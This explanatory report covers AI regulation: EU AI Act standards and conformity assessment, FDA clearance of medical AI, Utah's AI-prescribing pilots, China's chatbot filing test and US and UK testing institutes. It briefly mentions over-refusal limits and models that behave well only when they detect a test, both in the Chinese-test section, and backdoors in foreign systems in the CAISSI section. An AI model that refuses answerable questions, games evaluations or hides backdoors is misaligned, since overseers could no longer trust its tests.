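| Subject | Document | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026; cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
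| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still a draft in July 2026 |

The letters "prEN" mark a draft European standard. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, matters most to companies that want to use EN 18286, because a provider's quality management system has to include the risk management that Article 9 requires. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 also referred readers to prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights, although prEN 18228 was still a working draft at the time. The Commission cited EN 18286 almost a year after its enquiry began. At the same pace, it would cite the risk management standard in spring 2027. Citation could come sooner if the vote is omitted, or later if the Commission's assessment is critical.

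In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### If the standards fail

The Commission can issue its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including ones that do too little to protect fundamental rights. A company that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. A company that uses another method has to justify it as at least equivalent, so common specifications would put more pressure on companies than standards do.

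They would also address some of the complaints about JTC 21. A public authority would write the rules and answer for them, and anyone could read them free of charge in the Official Journal. But reviewing a draft is easier than writing one, and the dozen officials who took part in the 2025 review would need a lot of outside help to write technical rules on ten subjects. Much of that help would presumably come from the companies and consultants who already work on the standards.

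For the time being, the European Commission preferred to support JTC 21's work, and in February 2026 it said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to produce but would not give vendors a presumption of conformity.

### Private committees and public law

The legal objection to this system is that harmonised standards work much like law, yet private associations write them in closed meetings and sell them. iTeh Standards, for example, shows the opening pages of the EN 18286 draft and charges for the rest. A rejected job applicant would have to pay to find out what the vendor should have done.

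The legal basis for this objection comes from *James Elliott*. The Court of Justice can interpret only EU law, so it had to decide whether a text written by a private association qualified as EU law. It held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, because EU legislation gives it legal effects and the Commission initiates, manages and monitors its preparation.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. It reasoned that people must be able to read the rules that bind or protect them.

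In its judgment, the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can be protected by copyright, so standards bodies can continue to sell them while the Commission supplies copies to people who ask. The European Commission's view is that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public could claim a copy of EN 18286 under the ruling from October 2026, but could not claim copies of the drafts.

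Standards bodies get part of their income from selling standards, and Euronews reported doubts about how they would fund their work if the texts became free. The concern is reasonable, because secretariats, meetings and translations cost money. It is less persuasive for the AI standards, because the Commission has already given CEN and CENELEC several grants to develop them. European companies therefore have to buy texts that taxpayers are helping to fund.

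Making standards free to read would not answer the complaint about who writes them. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said the Commission was not responsible for the technical content of standards. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work. The Commission replied that it fully accepted a central role before, during and after the drafting. It also maintained that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law.

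This defence depends on separating technical content from political choice. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court has held that EU institutions may not hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. Deciding how to test whether a toy sheds small parts involves little discretion, but deciding how large a gap a CV-screening tool may show between men's and women's scores involves a great deal. EN 18286 is fairly easy to defend because it mostly organises how a provider meets duties that legislators have already set. The standards on risk management and data will be harder to defend if they set how much harm is acceptable. If they leave that to each company, the legal problem is smaller, but vendors and applicants will learn little more from them than from the Act.

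Harmonised standards are voluntary. A large developer could afford to argue its own interpretation of the Act before an authority, but a small CV-screening company would probably buy the standard, because otherwise it would have to hire lawyers and engineers to prove that it complies, without the benefit of the presumption of conformity.

Elected governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, which provides some political control. Applicants, employers and campaign groups cannot object themselves and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act for them. The Commission, which approved the standard, rules on the objection.

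## How a product is cleared for sale under the EU AI Act

Before a provider sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, someone has to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for most systems, but others need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Who does the check depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk.

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas where AI can seriously affect people's lives, such as employment, education, biometrics and border control. Annex I lists older EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component in one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside assessor to check the product.

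### Three products and their routes

The CV-screening tool is on the Annex III list because it concerns employment. Some software in the Annex III areas is exempt from the high-risk category because it does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a common format. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, and scoring applicants is a form of profiling. Article 43 of the Act, on conformity assessment, requires providers in every Annex III area except biometrics to follow internal control, a procedure that involves no notified body.

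Annex VI sets out internal control in three steps. The vendor first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. The vendor then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after the sale match the documentation. One employee may write that the training data are sufficiently representative and a colleague may confirm it, and nobody outside the company has to read either statement before employers start using the software.

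The options are different for a company that sells face recognition to stadiums for comparing people at the gates with photographs of banned fans. It can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for all the requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only the standard on quality management, so internal control was not yet an option for face recognition. Once the Commission cites the missing standards, providers that follow them can avoid outside assessment. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

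The third product is software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Its maker already needs an assessment by a notified body under the EU's medical device rules. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment, so the maker goes through only one procedure.

The original Act did not always require the assessor of such a product to examine the company's quality management system. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) warned that under the Commission's proposed correction, assessors of some products would no longer have to examine the AI itself. They considered both checks necessary because a single inspection reveals little about a system whose behaviour may change over time, and the final text requires both.

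Another gap they identified remains. If a product law requires no outside check, AI in the product is not high-risk under Annex I, however dangerous the product is. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside checks, so AI that serves as a safety component in them is not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements.

| | CV-screening tool | Stadium face recognition | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
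| Why it is high-risk | Annex III, employment | Annex III, biometrics | Annex I, medical devices |
| Who assesses it | The vendor | A notified body, unless the provider has followed standards or common specifications for all the requirements | A notified body, under the device rules |
| Notified body's number beside the CE mark | No | Yes, if one took part | Yes |
| Entry in the EU's AI database | Yes | Yes | No; devices have their own database |
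| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what happens when the face-recognition company applies to a notified body. The company chooses the body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another one. If it is refused, it can apply to another body, but notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse.

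The body assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. Where necessary, it can have full access to the data the company used to train and test the system, remotely if appropriate. It can also ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. For example, if the company reports a single error rate for all visitors, the body could ask for separate rates for women and for people with darker skin, and check them on photographs the company has never seen.

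The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. This protects trade secrets, but an assessor who suspects a hidden fault may have to spend a long time on weaker methods first.

If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before renewal. If it fails, the body must explain why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again. After certification the body carries out periodic audits, though Annex VII does not specify how often. During these audits it can visit the company's premises and test the system again.

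Two notified bodies could still read the same requirements differently. The draft standard prEN 18285 should make their work more consistent by setting out the phases of an assessment and the evidence needed for each requirement, according to VDE.

### Who can become a notified body

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It must show that it has competent staff and liability insurance, is independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors, and does not sell them advice. Accreditation is the preferred way to demonstrate competence. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for work under Annex VII. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 work to a different standard, which covers only management systems.

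The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. A designation covers only certain kinds of AI, identified by codes that the European Union introduced in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act. To assess the stadium system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video.

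The national authority monitors the notified bodies it has designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. This kind of supervision has failed before, notably when a notified body kept certifying a French company that made breast implants with industrial silicone.

It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The process started late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and bodies cannot apply for designation until those authorities exist. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported similar delays for medical devices. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the testing company DEKRA as the first body accredited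 to audit biometric systems under the Act, but accreditation is only a step towards designation. None of these sources gives a total, but the Commission's NANDO database is the official record of notified bodies for all EU product laws.

The Omnibus temporarily lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act. An authority must already have checked their impartiality and competence for the task, and they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026. On that reading, it would expire six months before the AI rules for medical devices take effect, and a body still waiting for designation would have to stop these assessments.

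### Declaration, CE mark and database entry

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It must keep the declaration for ten years and show it to authorities on request. The provider then adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, the mark must include that body's identification number.

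The CV-screening tool will therefore carry a CE mark even though nobody outside the company has examined it. An employer can tell that no notified body was involved because there is no identification number next to the mark, but only if the employer knows to look for that number. Jacobs and colleagues also warn providers that the mark does not protect them from claims for damage caused by a defective product.

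Providers of most Annex III systems must also register themselves and the system in an EU database before they start selling. The public can search most of it, but entries for police, migration and border systems go into a restricted section. Providers that decide their Annex III system is not high-risk must register too. The Omnibus shortened the form they fill in, but authorities can still ask for the reasoning behind their decision.

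### When an update needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count.

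A vendor that retrains its CV-screening model every week could face about fifty reassessments a year unless it plans for the changes. It could document that it will retrain weekly on new applications, keep the average difference between men's and women's scores below 2 points, and withhold any version that doesn't meet that limit. Retraining within those limits should not require a new assessment. Replacing the underlying model probably would, as would extending the tool from CVs to video interviews, because that changes its purpose.

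If the limits are loose, almost any update could count as planned, and under internal control the vendor decides whether an update exceeds them. The face-recognition company, by contrast, must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate.

A customer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. An employer that retrains the CV-screening tool on its own hiring records may meet this test. If it does, the Omnibus requires the original vendor to give the employer the technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow technical access for testing.

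### The new dates

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Union cited the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. It also moved machinery out of the Act's own procedure, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

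Systems already on the market by the relevant date do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that releases its CV-screening tool in November 2027 could go on selling that version for years without any assessment. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, so most would lose the exemption at a major update. However, the rule gives them a reason to delay such updates, including ones that would make the software fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

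### Should providers assess themselves?

Internal control covers seven of the eight Annex III areas, including hiring, credit scoring and asylum decisions. Critics object that it lets providers judge their own work against vague requirements when they have a financial interest in the result. Jacobs and three colleagues add that internal control requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, whereas Annex VII requires periodic audits. The provider must monitor its system after the sale, but no assessor checks that it does. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more to do if the law required more outside assessment. Their argument is still good, because AI systems can become more biased as they learn from their users.

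Defenders of the rule can point to the shortage of assessors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 Annex III systems needed a notified body and that ten bodies could each assess 40 a year. The last provider would wait five years, and careful providers would wait as long as careless ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. On that view, compulsory outside assessment would make the law worse.

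After a product goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and training data, test it, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fines should deter false declarations if authorities have enough staff to find them, but many member states were late in naming an authority.

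Checks after the sale also work best when people can notice the harm. Rejected job applicants rarely can, so complaints are a poor safeguard in hiring.

The shortage of assessors justifies starting with internal control, but less so as more bodies qualify. The Act lets the Commission extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other seven areas after considering how well internal control works and how much capacity notified bodies have. The Commission could, for example, require periodic outside audits of hiring software without requiring approval before sale. That would address much of the criticism and cost less than full assessment.

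### General-purpose models and the AI Office

A developer can release a general-purpose model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, in the EU without a conformity assessment or a CE mark. The developer must still document the model, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

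The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model.

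The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers of models with systemic risk agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the models, in addition to their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full risk assessment, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the evaluators and makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies, so the rigor of this outside testing depends largely on how closely the AI Office examines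 those decisions.

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission pointed developers to the Code instead, though the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a small vendor's tool based on the same model. The office can inspect a company's premises, examine its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. If a system it supervises needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the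 assessment and assigns it to a notified body, which the provider pays.

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). They can act on prohibited practices, transparency and general-purpose models, but not yet on the high-risk requirements. The European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work, met on 17 September to discuss enforcement priorities, recent incidents and assessment before sale. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, thought the agenda looked like that of a regulator with cases already under way. The agenda is weak evidence of active cases. Published decisions would be much stronger evidence, and the Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish those it makes against providers of the AI systems it supervises, including the company's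 name and any penalty.

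## Government approval before release: medical AI in the United States and chatbots in China

In the EU, a notified body decides whether the maker of tumour-finding X-ray software may sell it. In the United States, the maker applies to a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). China similarly requires public chatbots to get clearance from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before they launch.

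### How the FDA clears an AI device

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records from that definition. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Hospitals can therefore use a good deal of AI that the FDA has never examined.

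The FDA sorts devices into low, moderate and high risk. Most AI devices are moderate risk, and their makers generally use a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance. The X-ray company might cite an older tumour-finding program, run its own software on archived X-rays with known diagnoses, and show that it misses no more tumours than the older one. The FDA reviews this evidence but does not normally run the software itself.

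A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can take the De Novo route. If the FDA accepts the device, later products can cite it as their predicate. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, and its maker must supply clinical evidence that it is safe and effective, even if it resembles an older product.

The FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices, which it cautions is not comprehensive. The list had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). In July 2025, 1,195 of its 1,247 entries (96%) had come through the 510(k) pathway, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

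Comparing a new product with a predicate saves its maker from proving again what the FDA already accepts, but small losses in performance can add up. Suppose an original program finds 95% of tumours, and each successor cites the one before it and finds one percentage point fewer. A small study could easily miss a one-point gap, yet the fifth successor would find only 90%.

### The evidence behind clearances

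A review of 691 AI devices, summarised by IntuitionLabs, found that only 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. The lack of a trial matters less for software that reads images than for a drug, because a test on archived X-rays can show whether the software finds tumours. But such a test doesn't measure whether patients do better, which also depends on radiologists, who may ignore correct warnings or trust the software and stop looking carefully themselves.

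The same review found that companies had later recalled 5.8% of the devices, or about 40. Under American device law a recall can be a software fix, so some of these products may have stayed on the market. More devices may be faulty than were recalled, since the newest had been in use only briefly and a hospital may not notice that software misses slightly more tumours than it should.

Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release. Others want less regulation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA had considered exempting several types of AI radiology device from 510(k) review.

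### Updating a model within agreed limits

The FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay largely the same after clearance. If it changes significantly, the maker generally has to apply again, which discourages companies from retraining a model even when new data would improve it. In 2022 Congress approved a remedy, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the described changes without applying again.

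The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into three parts. For the X-ray software, they might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change | The company retrains the model every three months on new X-rays from hospitals that use it |
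| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and release each change | It tests each version on 5,000 unseen X-rays and releases it only if it finds at least 94% of tumours overall and 92% in every age group |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, including bias, and how the company will reduce the risks | The model may learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner, so the company also reports results for each hospital |

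The updates can be automatic or manual and can differ between hospitals. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), they must stay within the device's intended use, and most changes to the plan need a new submission. Teaching the X-ray software to find pneumonia as well as tumours would therefore require a new submission.

The EU also exempts changes planned in advance. A CV-screening vendor there sets its own limits on those changes, while the FDA has to agree to the limits the X-ray company sets.

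### Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Approval can also come in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a one-year pilot that began in October 2026. Software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults, from $4.99 a month. The state's AI office and its licensing division signed an agreement relaxing the state rules that would have prevented the pilot. The software examines photographs of the patient's face and a medical history, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It must refer severe cases and pregnant patients to a person.

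ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. In the final stage, doctors check a weekly sample.

The state's account differs in some details. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two doctors approving each prescription at the start, and monthly audits of at least 10% at the end. For a company to advance, doctors must agree with its software in at least 95% of cases, and the software must never have missed a case that it should have referred. If a patient is severely injured, the automatic prescriptions are paused and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

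Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. Agreement is a reasonable test for acne, where doctors follow well-known guidelines, though it doesn't measure whether patients' skin improves. The samples at the end are a weaker safeguard. If the software issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and three were seriously wrong, a 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time. The state would then depend on patients to report the harm.

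An earlier Utah pilot has been more controversial. Since the start of 2026, software from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

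The state has since tightened the Doctronic agreement. Originally the software could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so a good record on common blood-pressure pills could have qualified it to renew antidepressants at that stage too. Now it must complete 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, described the Doctronic pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). He does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Utah responds that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name and that patients can still sue.

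It is also unclear whether Utah's permission is enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review. The Utah office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction, but that doesn't answer her question.

### Filing a chatbot in China

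Chinese rules set extra requirements for online services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include most public chatbots. Under 2022 rules, the operator must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2023 rules on generative AI add a security assessment, which in practice the operator has to complete before launch.

The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there check the documents and test the model with their own questions. They pass the application to the national office, which decides. A company that builds on a model already on the CAC's list can usually register with the local office instead. Software that the public doesn't use is exempt. China calls the process filing, but it works like a licence because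 a company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot without it.

The CAC reported 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and it has kept adding to the list.

### What the Chinese test measures

Companies follow the test in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The T in its number marks it as voluntary, but it was written to support filing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

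The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by sex, age or health. The rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Much of the list comes from older law. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses a draft of an earlier version, found that the prohibitions generally matched China's 2019 rules on online content.

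The company must build its own banks of questions, update them at least monthly and test the model on random samples:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Safety of answers, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90%, as above |
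| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. The main text requires the 90% pass rate, while the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

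A company also may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". People must then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

The pass rate is an average, so it can conceal serious failures. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 could include about 25 on each. A model that gave unacceptable answers to every question on age, sex and health discrimination would then fail about 75 questions and still pass with 92.5%, though regulators might catch this with their own questions.

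The 31 risks do not include helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, although the broad items on national security and terrorism might cover some answers that give such help. The test grades a model's replies to questions, so it does not show what an AI agent would do if it could send emails or run code. It also does not check whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

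The standard's more demanding requirements may also be hard to enforce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the Standardization Administration of China text, points in its introduction to fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new versions.

### The two systems side by side

| | FDA clearance | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|
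| Who runs the tests | The maker; the FDA reviews the results | The company, then officials with their own questions |
| What counts as harm | Injury to patients, including from a missed diagnosis | Unacceptable content, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy |
| How updates work | A new submission for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | The company repeats its own assessment after important updates |
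| Time for approval | Targets of 90 days for 510(k), 150 for De Novo and 180 for most premarket approvals | 30 working days for the algorithm filing; no fixed limit for the security assessment, which can take months |

The FDA's targets exclude the days it spends waiting for the maker to answer questions, and the maker may need much longer than that to gather its evidence before applying. In China, a company can put the test's few thousand questions to a chatbot in a day, though people then need time to judge the answers. The officials' review makes the total time uncertain.

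China's rule on updates is easier for companies, but they have to decide for themselves which updates are "important" because the standard does not define the term. An FDA plan takes more work at the start, but the company then knows which changes it can make.

### Should general-purpose models need a licence?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that developers should need a licence for the most capable models. A US order now rules out mandatory licensing, but other governments could still adopt it.

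The best argument for requiring a licence is that some harms are irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's parameters and the model turns out to help people make weapons, nobody can recover the copies, whereas the maker of a faulty X-ray program can usually correct it at every hospital. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows most about the model, instead of leaving a regulator to discover the danger after release.

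The FDA can judge X-ray software because it has a defined purpose and the right answers are known. A general-purpose model may write poetry, give legal advice and control other software, and no single study could cover all of that. Even within medicine, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the agency's paper suggests assessing the competence of such devices with benchmarks and then confirming it clinically. Some people would go further and regulate them more like health professionals than devices.

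Comparison with a predicate would work poorly for frontier models. A new model may be dangerous because it can do things its predecessor could not, so similar behaviour on most tasks would be weak evidence that it is safe.

The Chinese system shows that a state can require approval for hundreds of general-purpose services without stopping companies from releasing new ones quickly. China can do this because it uses one inexpensive test, which mostly checks for content that the law already restricted. A government worried about biological weapons or loss of human control would need different tests, and experts agree much less about what those should be. A licence based on a poor test could do harm by persuading the public that officials had dealt with the danger.

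Licensing also costs large companies less, relative to their size, than small ones, so some caution is reasonable when the head of a leading developer proposes it. A licence that applies only at release does nothing about a model that the developer is already using internally or that someone steals before then.

Change control plans could reduce the delay. A developer might agree with a regulator that it can update a model freely as long as each version stays below a set score on tests of how much it helps with cyberattacks, and must apply again if a version exceeds that score. Regulators could also stage access as Utah does, starting with a small number of users and close review. This works for acne because mistakes are fairly common, usually mild and easy for a doctor to recognise. A model's first few hundred users probably wouldn't include anyone trying to make a weapon, so a lack of incidents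 among them would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

A licence is therefore easier to justify for a specific use, such as prescribing, or for a few severe dangers with agreed tests, than for everything a general-purpose model can do.

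## Government institutes that test advanced models

Since November 2023, Britain and the United States have each had a public institute that tests frontier models, though neither country requires a licence for them. Each institute asks developers for access to their models, often before release, runs its own tests and tells the developers what it found. The institutes do not examine finished products such as a CV-screening tool, though they may have tested the model it was built on.

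### Institutes without a statute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the AI Safety Summit that November. The United States founded its own institute during the same summit, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Both governments created their institutes by executive decision. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department.

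Unlike the EU AI Office, neither institute can demand a model from a company, because no legislature gave them powers. At the 2023 summit, several leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of them had still not let the British institute test their models before release.

A new government can also change an institute's purpose. In February 2025 British ministers renamed theirs the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards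 and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

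NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. This is in tension with its testing role, because promoting the industry abroad gives the centre some reason to avoid embarrassing it at home.

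The American institute is much smaller than the British one. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. A wiki page, *US AI Safety Institute*, gives the American institute's initial budget in March 2024 as $10 million too, so its funding does not seem to have grown with the number and ability of the models it tests.

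The American centre has also lost several directors. Collin Burns lost the job within days of becoming director in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that Fall had resigned, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman to the department, cites public reports that the White House forced out both men. The head of NIST has been acting director since Fall left.

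### The international network

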